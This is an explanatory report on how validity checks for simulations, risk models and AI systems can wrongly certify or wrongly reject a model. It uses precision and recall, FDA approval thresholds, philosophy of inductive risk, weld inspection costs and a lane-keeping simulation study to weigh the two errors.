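# Precision and recall in safety-critical validity checks: why wrongly certifying a model costs more than wrongly rejecting it

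## What a validity check decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

A validity check is a procedure for deciding whether a model is good enough for a stated use. Engineers run such checks on simulations before using them in place of physical tests, and hospitals run them on risk scores before doctors act on the scores. A check can be wrong in two ways, by certifying a model that is not good enough or by rejecting one that is. Precision and recall, two standard measures of how well a procedure sorts things into classes, describe how often these errors happen, though people often misread them. Where a bad model can hurt someone, wrongly certifying it usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting a good one. This difference affects how strict a check should be, how to score it, and how far to trust the score.

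### Model, use and tolerance

This report uses "model" broadly, for simulations, statistical risk models, machine-learning predictors and general-purpose AI systems, because the same two errors arise with all of them. The US Department of Defense (DoD) (2024), in its instruction on military simulation, also defines the word broadly, as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process. US bank regulators define it more narrowly. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data and produces estimates. The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it describes as too new and fast-changing. The exclusion of AI is a recent choice, since the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk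 Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 letter with this text in April 2026.

A model is valid only for a particular use. *Verification, Validation, and Testing* (Balci, 1998), a handbook chapter on simulation, recommends the phrase "sufficiently valid" because 60% accuracy may be enough for one decision while another needs 95%. The DoD instruction distinguishes validation, which determines how closely a model matches the real world from the perspective of its intended use, from accreditation, which officially certifies that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Validation therefore yields a degree, while accreditation yields a yes or a no. In this report, a validity check includes the yes-or-no decision but doesn't require an outside authority. A team leader who tells colleagues that a simulator is good enough to rely on has certified it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny,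 Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, uses "certification" in the same loose sense.

The stated use has to be fairly detailed before anyone can decide whether a model is valid for it. Under the DoD instruction, it must include the class of problem, the way the user will apply the model, and the kind of output that matters. Balci's running example is a simulation of a traffic intersection in Blacksburg, Virginia. A version that assumes cars arrive at a constant rate may be good enough for the evening rush hour but badly wrong for the rest of the day, when the rate varies. The same program is then valid for one use and invalid for another.

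Tolerance is the largest model error that is acceptable for the intended use. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, where the intended use sets the tolerance. The same chapter compares two ways of forecasting the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. One repeats today's high and is within 14°F of the actual high on 90% of days. The other, the National Weather Service forecast, is within 6°F on 90% of days. Someone who needs a forecast within 14°F on 90% of days can use either, but someone who needs it within 6°F has to reject the simple rule.

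The definition of an error is also a choice. Most checks compare a model's outputs with measurements. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) argues that this can be stricter than necessary, and proposes checking whether the model leads to the same decision as a more detailed one. Suppose a controller brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than 40 meters. If a model puts an obstacle at 22 meters when it is really at 25, the model is off by 12%, but the car still brakes correctly. If the obstacle is really at 39 meters, an error of the same size could put it beyond 40, and the car would not brake.

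The evidence limits how fine a tolerance anyone can check. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines language models that simulate how people respond to an intervention. Researchers check these simulations by comparing the simulated effect with the effect in a human study. A pass supports agreement only within the chosen margin. For independent comparisons, the paper derives a minimum margin of 1.645 times the human study's standard error, a measure of its sampling noise. A use that needs a finer margin first needs a more precise human study, however good the simulation is.

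Because the tolerance strongly affects the verdict, evaluators may be tempted to choose it after seeing the results. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) guards against this by requiring an accreditation plan at the start of the process that includes the acceptability criteria and the acceptable uncertainty. *A Validation Framework for Quantum Simulation of Spin Dynamics* (2026) finds no universal threshold and ties each threshold to the scientific task. It allows four outcomes: validated, provisionally consistent, inconclusive, and not validated. The intermediate outcomes may well describe the evidence accurately, but someone still has to make a binary decision about whether to use the model.

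### The check as a classifier

Once the use and the tolerance are fixed, every model is either valid or invalid, but the check cannot observe which directly. *V&V, Risks and Metrics* (2009), a set of slides on verification and validation, explains that "validating a model for its intended application" really means acquiring evidence that the model is valid for it. Evidence can mislead, so the check can reject a valid model or accept an invalid one. With the two correct verdicts, that makes four possible cases. The check is therefore a classifier, a procedure that sorts items into classes. One class is conventionally labeled "positive", and here that class is "valid".

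| | Check certifies the model | Check rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model really valid** | Correct certification (true positive, TP) | Wrong rejection (false negative, FN) |
| **Model really invalid** | Wrong certification (false positive, FP) | Correct rejection (true negative, TN) |

Four ratios built from these counts do most of the work:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). Of everything certified, the share that is really valid.
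- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). Of everything really valid, the share that the check certifies.
- Wrong-certification rate = FP / (FP + TN). Of everything really invalid, the share that the check certifies.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). Of everything submitted, the share that is really valid.

Other papers also make "valid" the positive class. *Optimized data exploration applied to the simulation of a chemical process* (2019) does so for runs of a chemical simulation, and *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) does so for inputs to the software libraries on which neural networks run. The second case shows that the name of an error doesn't determine how harmful it is. If the classifier accepts an invalid input, the tester wastes one run, but if it rejects a valid one, the tester may lose an input that would have exposed a bug. The false positive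 is less harmful in that setting because of what happens after the classification, which the table does not show.

Precision and the wrong-certification rate are easy to confuse because both depend on how many invalid models the check certifies. The wrong-certification rate is the probability that an invalid model is certified, while precision is the probability that a certified model is valid. Someone about to rely on a certified model wants to know the precision, which cannot be calculated from the wrong-certification rate without the base rate of valid models.

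For example, suppose a check certifies 95% of valid models and 5% of invalid ones, so its recall is 95% and its wrong-certification rate is 5%. We run it on batches of 1,000 models that differ only in how many are valid.

| Base rate | Valid models certified | Invalid models certified | Precision | Precision if every model is certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 99.4% | 90% |
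| 50% | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | about 68% | 10% |

The check is the same in every row, but about one certificate in 170 is wrong at a base rate of 90%, compared with nearly one in three at a base rate of 10%.

The general formula takes one step. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *w* for the wrong-certification rate. Of *N* models, *bN* are valid and the check certifies *rbN* of those; (1 − *b*)*N* are invalid and the check certifies *w*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Divide the valid certificates by all certificates, and *N* cancels:

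precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *w*(1 − *b*))

The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (*r* / *w*) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

A certificate multiplies the odds that a model is valid by *r*/*w*, which is 95/5 = 19 in the example. Odds of 9 to 1 become 171 to 1, even odds become 19 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, just over 2 to 1. To get from 1 to 9 to 171 to 1 with the same recall, the check would need a wrong-certification rate of about 0.06%, 81 times lower than the example's 5%. A check that is adequate for an experienced team's models can therefore be too weak for a batch of untested submissions.

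A check that certifies everything never rejects a valid model, so its recall is 100%. It also certifies every invalid model, so its wrong-certification rate is 100%, the ratio *r*/*w* is 1, and its precision equals the base rate, as the last column shows. Where nine models in ten are valid, its precision is 90%. The careful check has a precision of 68% where one model in ten is valid. Comparing the two on precision alone would favor the check that certifies everything, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

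Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not help. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, give the standard objection that always answering "no" is 99% accurate when a phenomenon occurs in 1% of cases. In the example above, accuracy is 95% in every row, so it does not show the difference that matters to someone holding a certificate.

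Recall and the wrong-certification rate carry over better from one set of models to another. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, neither depends on the ratio of positive to negative cases, because each is a proportion within one class. But they stay the same only if the kinds of models within each class stay the same. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2015), in *Use of the Interval Statistical Procedure for Simulation Model Validation*, treat the chance of each error as a function of the true difference between model and system, and a model just beyond the tolerance is far more likely to be certified by mistake than one far beyond it. The 5% figure is therefore an average over invalid models, some much further from the system than others. If developers learn to remove the gross faults before they submit, the base rate improves, but the invalid models that remain are near misses, and a larger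 share of them will be certified.

The base rate is seldom known when the decision has to be made, because the check is needed only when nobody knows which submissions are valid. It has to be estimated from how similar models later performed, or from a more intensive investigation of a sample. If neither is available, one can at least run the formula for several plausible base rates and see whether the conclusion changes.

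Published error figures need to be compared with care, because papers use different denominators. The chemical-process study reports a "ratio of false positives", which divides wrong certifications by the entire test set. In the example with a 10% base rate, that ratio is 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%. The wrong-certification rate is 45 out of the 900 invalid models, or 5%. The share of certificates that are wrong is 45 out of 140, or 32%. A reader could reasonably take any of these for "the false positive rate".

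Most checks also have an adjustable cutoff, and they certify a model if its score clears it. Lowering the cutoff certifies more valid models and more invalid ones, so recall and the wrong-certification rate both rise, while precision generally falls. Where to set the cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### How the names swap

So far, "valid" has been the positive class. Much of safety engineering uses the opposite class, which swaps false positives and false negatives. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend watching precision when an autonomous vehicle's software decides whether it is safe to turn right, and recall when it decides whether another vehicle is in its path. Both questions may apply to the same turn. If the car turns into oncoming traffic, the software has given a false positive to "is it safe?" and a false negative to "is something there?".

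When the positive class is "hazard present", the dangerous error is a missed hazard, so recall becomes the safety metric. This is why a driving-safety monitor can be graded with a measure such as the F3 score, which combines precision and recall but treats recall as three times as important. People who want to avoid the same accident can disagree about whether to put recall or precision first because they have defined the positive class differently.

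Making "invalid" the positive class in the worked example gives precision and recall new values instead of simply exchanging the old ones. Recall becomes the share of invalid models that the check catches, TN / (TN + FP). This is one minus the wrong-certification rate, or 95% at any base rate. Precision becomes the share of rejected models that are invalid, TN / (TN + FN). At a base rate of 90%, that is 95 out of 140, or about 68%. The same check on the same 1,000 models therefore has a precision of 99.4% under one labeling and 68% under the other. A hazard engineer who demands high recall under the new labeling is asking for a low wrong-certification rate, not for high precision as the earlier table defines it. At low base rates, a check can meet that demand and still issue certificates that are often wrong.

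Simulation specialists use a third vocabulary, which comes from statistical testing. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and keeping a false one is a type II error. In simulation validation the null hypothesis is usually "the model is valid", so wrongly rejecting a model is a type I error and wrongly certifying one is a type II error. Balci and Sargent (1981), in *A methodology for cost-risk analysis in the statistical validation of simulation models*, named the probability of each error after the person it harms. The probability of rejecting a valid model is the model builder's risk, since the builder has to rework a model that needed no work. The probability of accepting an invalid model is the model user's risk, since the user relies on a model that should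 have been sent back.

These two risks don't depend on the base rate of valid models either. The builder's risk is one minus recall, and the user's risk is the wrong-certification rate; both are 5% in the worked example. The chance that a certified model is invalid does depend on the base rate. In the example, it is 5% when the base rate is 50% and 32% when the base rate is 10%. A user could easily mistake "model user's risk: 5%" for this chance, but the two are equal in the example only at the 50% base rate.

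Whether a wrong certification is a type I or type II error depends on the null hypothesis. Sargent and colleagues keep "valid" as the null in their interval test, which replaces exact equality between model and system with an acceptable range, so a wrong certification is a type II error. If the null is instead "the model is invalid", it becomes a type I error. The term "false positive" can also change meaning between fields, because in statistics a positive result normally means that the test rejected the null hypothesis. With "valid" as the null, a positive result means that the test rejected the model, and a wrong certification is a false negative.

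Balci adds a type III error, solving the wrong problem, which has no cell in the two-by-two table. For example, a traffic model might be valid for comparing light timings when the real problem is a missing turn lane. A check could correctly certify that model, but the model would not help fix the traffic. Precision and recall are calculated for a stated use, so they cannot show whether that use addresses the right problem.

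| Setting | Starting point | Wrong certification is | Wrong rejection is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity check | Positive class: "valid" | False positive; lowers precision | False negative; lowers recall |
| Hazard detection | Positive class: "hazard present" | False negative, or miss; lowers recall | False positive, or false alarm; lowers precision |
| Simulation validation | Null hypothesis: "the model is valid" | Type II error; model user's risk | Type I error; model builder's risk |
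| Test with the burden reversed | Null hypothesis: "the model is invalid" | Type I error | Type II error |
| Access control | Claim: "this person is authorized" | False accept | False reject |

"Wrong certification" and "wrong rejection" mean the same thing in every row because they describe what happened to the model, regardless of which class is called positive. Unless otherwise stated, "precision" and "recall" treat "valid" as the positive class.

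## The argument that wrong certification costs more

Where a failure can injure people, writers on validation usually treat wrong certification as the worse error. Sargent and colleagues ask analysts to consider both errors but single out the model user's risk as the one to keep small. Four premises support this view: a bad model can hurt people, many people rely on one certificate, nobody can undo an injury, and the people injured rarely built the model. These premises don't settle the matter everywhere, since in drug approval, where regulators face the same two errors, wrong rejection is sometimes the worse error.

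### Four premises and their weak points

The premise about severity is that injuring someone is worse than wasting effort. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. If engineers wrongly certify a simulation of a car's brakes, the car may go on sale with brakes that are too weak. If they wrongly reject it, they spend a few more weeks on modeling or go back to the test track. Certification can also lead people to drop other safeguards. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) quotes an official British review of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that sophisticated models had given "false assurance" that banks could ignore other warning signs.

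This comparison sets a bad outcome of wrong certification against a mild outcome of wrong rejection. Many wrong certifications hurt nobody, for instance because the model's error never changes a decision, and some wrong rejections lead to deaths. A hospital that turns down an accurate sepsis alarm will miss patients the alarm would have caught. The premise is strongest when the model only replaces a test that engineers could still run, because a rejection then wastes little more than time and money. When the model itself would protect people, someone has to compare the expected harm of both errors.

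Exposure seems to make a wrong certification worse, because a fault in a certified simulator can spoil every design that engineers test on it. But a wrongly rejected model would also have had many users, and all of them lose its benefits. A rough formula shows when exposure matters:

cost of a wrong certification = *h* × *U*

cost of a wrong rejection = *R* + *g* × *V*

Here *h* is the average harm per use of the invalid model and *g* the average benefit per use of the valid one, both compared with what people would otherwise do. *U* is the number of uses before someone finds the fault and withdraws the invalid model. *V* is the number of uses lost before the valid model is accepted, and *R* is the cost of the rework. If twice as many people want the model, *U* and *V* both double. Popularity therefore raises the cost ratio when rework is the main cost of a rejection, but has almost no effect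 when the lost benefits are much larger than the cost of the rework.

Suppose an invalid model for dispatching ambulances causes one extra death per 10,000 calls, and a valid one prevents one death per 10,000. If it takes 100,000 calls to discover the fault, wrongly certifying the invalid model leads to ten extra deaths. If the builder of a wrongly rejected model returns with better evidence after 20,000 calls, the rejection leads to two deaths that the model would have prevented, plus some rework. The wrong certification leads to five times as many deaths in this example only because it lasts five times as long.

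A wrong rejection usually ends sooner than a wrong certification because the builder hears about it at once and can improve the model or add evidence. A wrong certification lasts until someone notices it, and the National Academies warn that safety problems are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world. An accident may then reveal the error, whereas more testing can correct a wrong rejection without hurting anyone.

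But a rejection can also do permanent damage. A patient who dies while a good treatment is under review gains nothing from its later approval, and a small developer may run out of money before resubmitting. Certificates can also be easy to withdraw. If a company first releases a model to a few closely monitored users, *U* may be small even for a bad model. How reversible each error is depends largely on the arrangements for monitoring and resubmission, which an organization can change.

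The remaining premise is that the two errors harm different people. As the terms "builder's risk" and "user's risk" suggest, a wrong rejection falls mainly on the builder and a wrong certification on users, though a bad model can also hurt bystanders. A harm is the same size whoever bears it, and users also lose from a wrong rejection if the model would have helped them, but who is harmed still matters for consent and for incentives. The builder chose to submit the model, whereas a pedestrian in front of a badly validated car never agreed to the risk. A builder who gains from approval and pays little for accidents will also tend to submit models that aren't ready, which lowers the base rate of valid models and therefore the precision of the check. A strict check discourages such submissions, though making builders pay for accidents might work as well.

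### Rejection leaves the existing practice in place

When a model is rejected, people continue with their existing practice, which has its own risks. Di Francesco and colleagues argue that anyone assessing a new model should weigh its risk against its benefits and the risk of existing practice. They apply a British regulatory principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever is responsible for a hazard must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

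Their example is the inspection of welds from X-ray images. Human inspection costs £350 per image, and they assume that inspectors never make mistakes, which is unrealistic but holds the software to the highest possible standard. A neural network is much faster but makes mistakes. In a test on 246 images, it passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. In a hybrid scheme, an inspector checks only the welds that the network flags for cracking or for lack of penetration, a defect in which the weld metal does not reach deep enough. For a sound weld, this scheme costs £44 on average, compared with £350 for full human inspection. For a cracked weld, it costs £3,441 compared with £1,350, because some cracks go unrepaired and lead to failures.

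If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid scheme is cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. On the same assumption, rejecting the scheme wastes about £109 per weld on a project where 90% of welds are sound, and adopting it wastes about £88 per weld on one where 80% are sound. These costs are similar, even though the calculation includes failures caused by missed defects, because keeping human inspection costs money on every weld.

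This result depends on the cost assigned to a failure, which averages about £97,500 for the most dangerous kind of weld. Most people would set a far higher figure if a rupture could kill someone, and the hybrid scheme would then need a larger share of sound welds to break even.

Di Francesco and colleagues also work out when to stop testing. New test data are worth paying for only if they could change the choice of method. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the network's error rates would be worth up to £5,107. For sound welds they expect no gain from further testing, because better knowledge of the error rates is unlikely to change the decision. They treat the ALARP test as met once further verification would cost more than it is worth. This is a lenient reading, since the principle as they define it lets an operator stop only when the cost is disproportionate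 to the benefit, not just slightly larger.

A check that compares a model only with a fixed safety standard, and not with existing practice, may reject a model that would halve the number of accidents, because the remaining accidents would still exceed the standard. The National Academies describe the same trade-off for tolerable risk, the level of risk that society accepts in a given setting. Setting that level too high reduces safety, while setting it too low holds back innovation. Their report gives the example of the Wright brothers, who accepted much more risk than anyone would accept in aviation today. But the brothers mainly risked their own lives, so their example is a poor guide to certifying something that endangers bystanders.

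Checkers may also have trouble learning what is lost when they reject a good model. A certified model's failure may lead to an accident and an inquiry, but nobody uses a rejected model, so nobody finds out if it was good. Checkers who hear only about wrong certifications have a reason to tighten the rules after each one and no similar reason to loosen them. One remedy is to run a sample of rejected models alongside the existing practice, without acting on their outputs, and count how many would have done well. Checkers don't inevitably become more cautious, though. Builders complain about rejections they think are wrong, and a checker employed by the builder may be under pressure to approve.

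### Drug approval as a counter-case

Drug approval raises the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that doesn't work, which corresponds to a wrong certification, or reject one that does. By convention, a trial limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5% and has around an 80% chance of detecting an effective one, so it is about eight times as likely to miss an effective drug as to pass an ineffective one.

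Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated whether the costs of the two errors justify these numbers. They assumed that approving an ineffective drug costs *c*₁ per patient in side effects, and that rejecting an effective one costs *c*₂ per patient in continuing illness. With *N* patients and even odds that the drug works, the expected cost after the trial is proportional to

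*N* × *c*₁ × P(approve, if ineffective) + *N* × *c*₂ × P(reject, if effective)

They added the costs of the trial, including the delay for people waiting for the drug, and looked for the trial size and approval threshold that minimized the total. Their cost estimates came from a study of disease in the United States in 2010, which rates loss of health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). They set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using that study's data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. For *c*₂, they used the severity of each disease given the treatments then available. The table shows five of their 25 diseases, with the cost ratio and precision calculated from their figures.

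| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Cost ratio (*c*₁/*c*₂) | Best rate of approving ineffective drugs | Rate of rejecting effective drugs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1.2% | 78% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1.3% | 86% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1.5% | 92% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 99% |
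| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 99% |

For pancreatic cancer, a wrong approval does about a tenth as much harm as a wrong rejection. The best test would pass more than a quarter of the ineffective drugs, and more than one in five of its approvals would be a mistake. The conventional 2.5% threshold is stricter than the best threshold for 20 of the 25 diseases and more lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and prostate cancer. In the journal version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges for the best threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

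The number of patients has surprisingly little influence on the threshold. *N* multiplies both error costs, so it cancels once the size of the trial is fixed. It still affects how large the trial should be, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found that above about 200,000 patients the best threshold no longer depends on it. For a trial of a given size, minimizing the expected cost gives

cutoff = *μ*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*μ*

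where the cutoff is the test score a drug needs for approval, and *μ* is the average score of an effective drug. An ineffective drug scores 0 on average. If the two errors cost the same, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies midway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, *μ* is about 2.8 and *c*₂/*c*₁ about 10, which moves the cutoff from 1.4 down to 0.6.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a drug is as likely to work as not. With other odds, *c*₂/*c*₁ in the formula has to be multiplied by the odds that the drug works. If only one candidate in ten works, those odds are 1 to 9, and the figure for pancreatic cancer drops from about 10 to about 1.1. Recalculating the best trial size and threshold then lowers the 27.9% to about 4%, which removes most of the case for leniency even though the disease is just as deadly. The cost estimates also cover only health, so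 they leave out the money that patients and insurers spend on useless drugs.

A real dispute of this kind arose over AMX0035, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, after a trial with 137 patients suggested that it slowed the disease. Richard Bedlack, who directs an ALS clinic at Duke University, told the FDA that "it comes down to which mistake you would rather make", according to the blog Healthcare Economist. He doubted that many people would be angry if the drug turned out not to work. *Tolerating False Positives*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, says the FDA seemed to worry more about rejecting a useful drug than about approving a useless one, as it had with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA approved AMX0035 in 2022. This turned out to be the mistake Bedlack preferred, because a larger trial found no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2024.

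The conventional limit on wrong approvals is still central to FDA policy. The FDA's draft guidance allows Bayesian trials, which combine new data with earlier information, to supply the main evidence for a drug. But the first design method in the guidance is to calibrate the trial to the usual type I error rate, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, noted with some disappointment.

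### Who should weigh the consequences

Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether people who judge evidence should also consider the consequences of being wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid doing so. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

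The claim that a model is valid is a hypothesis of this kind. On Rudner's view, the model's intended use determines both how much error is acceptable and how sure the checker must be that the model's error is within that limit.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that the same hypothesis can have more than one use. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Applying the stricter standard to both would mean rejecting the batch for the monkeys even though the evidence is good enough for them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable the hypothesis is and leave the decision to the physician and the veterinarian.

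However, Jeffrey also allowed for a separate decision on each use, and certifying a model for a stated use is such a decision. His objection therefore has little force against a certifier who names the use and knows what is at stake, but it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the certificate for a different use. Suppose engineers certify a braking simulator for choosing which designs to test on the track, and a colleague later uses it to decide which cars can skip track testing. The required accuracy might be the same, but a mistake would be much more dangerous, so the original evidence may not be enough.

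Rudner had already considered the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that saying a hypothesis is 95% probable means accepting a second hypothesis about that probability, and someone has to decide whether the evidence for the second hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was among the most serious difficulties for his view. Douglas later revived the point in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and wrote that, to her knowledge, none of Rudner's critics had addressed it, although Jeffrey had addressed it without resolving it.

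In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas offers a more practical argument about the choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. She takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and finds the same risk in the handling of data. In a 1978 study of the pollutant dioxin, toxicologists looked for tumors on slides of rat liver. Pathologists examined the slides again in 1980 and 1990, and each evaluation produced different tumor counts. In 1990, seven experts had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which leads to weaker regulation, while calling them all cancerous has the opposite effect. Hiding the doses would not have fully blinded the pathologists, because the slides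 from the two higher doses showed recognizable liver damage.

Test engineers make similar choices when they label a near-collision as a pass or discard a run as faulty. If the certifier then receives a single error rate, the engineers have already done part of the weighing and may not have recorded it. MacGillivray (2019) would keep value judgments out of the risk assessment and put them in a structured decision analysis. For doubtful runs, engineers can do this simply by reporting the results under both ways of counting. If the verdict is the same either way, the certifier needn't worry about how the engineers counted those runs.

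Someone who signs certificates can't follow Jeffrey's main advice completely. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientific advisers, arguing partly from the form in which they have to communicate their results. A certificate that allows only "valid" or "not valid" is an extreme case of a fixed form. The signer can attach a probability and state how bad each kind of error was assumed to be, so that a user with different stakes can reconsider, but other users will still take the signature as permission to go ahead.

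Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for considering the foreseeable consequences of their errors. For a certifier, this includes the consequences of wrongly rejecting a model. Which error calls for more caution depends on the setting. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

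### When the asymmetry holds, shrinks or reverses

Wrong certification costs more whenever *h* × *U* is larger than *R* + *g* × *V*. When there is a safe alternative and a fault could stay hidden for a long time, we don't need precise cost estimates to know that wrong certification is the worse error. A simulator meant to replace crash tests usually meets both conditions, because the test track is still available and a flaw in the simulator could affect several car designs before anyone has an accident in one of them.

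The difference shrinks as the existing practice gets worse, because wrongly rejecting a model then forgoes a larger improvement. It also shrinks if people can detect a bad model quickly and switch it off. But monitoring helps only where the first failure is tolerable. If a model controls a reactor's emergency shutdown, a single failure may be catastrophic even if people discover the fault immediately afterward.

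Wrongly rejecting a model does more harm than wrongly certifying one when people are already suffering serious harm that a valid model would prevent, an invalid model would add little to that harm, and a rejected model is unlikely to be resubmitted soon. An over-cautious check can also create a hazard, for example by leaving a robot stopped in a dangerous place. Even when wrong rejection is more harmful, a lenient check isn't necessarily justified. If most submitted models are invalid, it certifies many invalid models for each valid one it saves from rejection, so the decision depends on the share of submissions that are valid as well as on how harmful each error is.

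Whether wrongly certifying a model does more harm than wrongly rejecting it can also depend on how the model is used. If a hospital adds a sepsis alarm to the checks its nurses already make, a patient whose sepsis the alarm misses is roughly as safe as they would have been without it. But if the hospital makes fewer checks because it has the alarm, the same miss can lead to the patient's death.

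## Which wrong certifications are dangerous

The harm from a wrongly certified model depends on the direction of the model's error. If a simulation overstates how far a car stays from the edge of its lane, engineers may approve a car that drifts into the next lane. If it understates that distance, they may spend months fixing steering that was fine. If both errors are the same size, a check that measures only size would not distinguish between them.

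The size of an error also matters, but mainly in relation to how close the system is to the safety limit. An error that is harmless far from the limit can change the decision near it, as when a braking controller misjudges the distance to an obstacle.

### The lane-keeping study

Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles*, built this distinction into a procedure for approving cars by simulation. They took their test from a United Nations regulation on steering. A car with a lane-keeping assistant drives through a curve, the driver briefly lets go of the wheel, and the car must not touch the lane markings. They compared a real car with a simulated one in 17 scenarios, each a combination of speed and sideways acceleration, with at least two runs per scenario. For every run they recorded the smallest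 distance between the car's outer edges and the lane markings.

They compared the whole distribution of these distances, since averaging would lose information. For any given distance, one can plot the share of runs in which the car came at least that close to the line. This gives one rising curve for the real car and another for the simulated car. Where the real car's curve lies to the left, the real car came closer to the line than the simulation predicted, and the area between the curves measures the error on the dangerous side. Where it lies to the right, the area measures the error on the harmless side. (Parts of the paper's text reverse left and right, but the results fit only this reading.)

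In one scenario, at 118 km/h, the left area was 0.04 m and the right area was 0.01 m. Reporting only the total mismatch of 0.05 m would not show that most of the error was on the dangerous side. The difference between the areas equals the difference between the two averages, so the real car ran on average about 3 cm closer to the line than the simulated one.

To apply these results to new scenarios, Riedmaier and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each area from speed and sideways acceleration. They then added a margin from a 95% prediction interval, which allows for the regression being wrong about a scenario nobody has driven. The pass rule uses the worst edge of the resulting range:

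lower edge = simulated distance − predicted dangerous-side error − margin

The car passes only if the lower edge is above zero. Suppose the predicted error is 1 cm and the margin is 3 cm. A simulated car that clears the line by 10 cm has a lower edge of 6 cm and passes, while one that clears it by 3 cm has a lower edge of −1 cm and fails. The harmless-side errors give an upper edge, which doesn't affect the result because no car fails for staying too far from the line. For a quantity with a maximum, such as braking distance, the car would pass only if the upper edge were below that maximum.

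Most of the dangerous-side errors were zero, and the largest was 0.04 m. The harmless-side errors were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 m, and the margin raised them to between 0.3 and 0.5 m. The simulated car passed about half of 62 further scenarios, and allowing for the dangerous-side error changed only one verdict. Subtracting the larger error regardless of direction would have taken up to half a meter off distances that were often already small, and many more scenarios would have failed.

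The rule protects better against a steady bias than against one bad run, because each area averages over several runs. The 95% also applies to each scenario separately, so the true error may well exceed the margin in at least one of the 62 scenarios.

### What 17 scenarios say about precision and recall

The same study shows how well a simulated pass predicts a real one. Here the simulation is the check, and the positive class is "the real car passes this scenario". The simulated car passed 10 of the 17 scenarios and the real car passed 16. We can't tell from these totals whether the simulated car also failed the one scenario that the real car failed.

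| | Simulated car failed it too | Simulated car passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong passes | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong failures | 6 | 7 |
| Correct failures | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| Recall | 62.5% | about 56% |
| Wrong-certification rate | 0% | 100% |

The first possibility is more likely, since the simulated car usually ran closer to the line than the real one. Either way, the simulated car failed six or seven scenarios that the real car passed. The simulation's precision is at least 90%, but the real car passed 94% of the scenarios, so in the worse case the simulation's passes would be slightly less reliable than assuming the real car passes every scenario.

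There was only one real failure, so the wrong-certification rate can only be 0% or 100%, and the pass and fail counts provide almost no information about the more dangerous error. The distance measurements are much more informative because we can see from every run how far the simulation was from the truth and in which direction, even when both cars passed.

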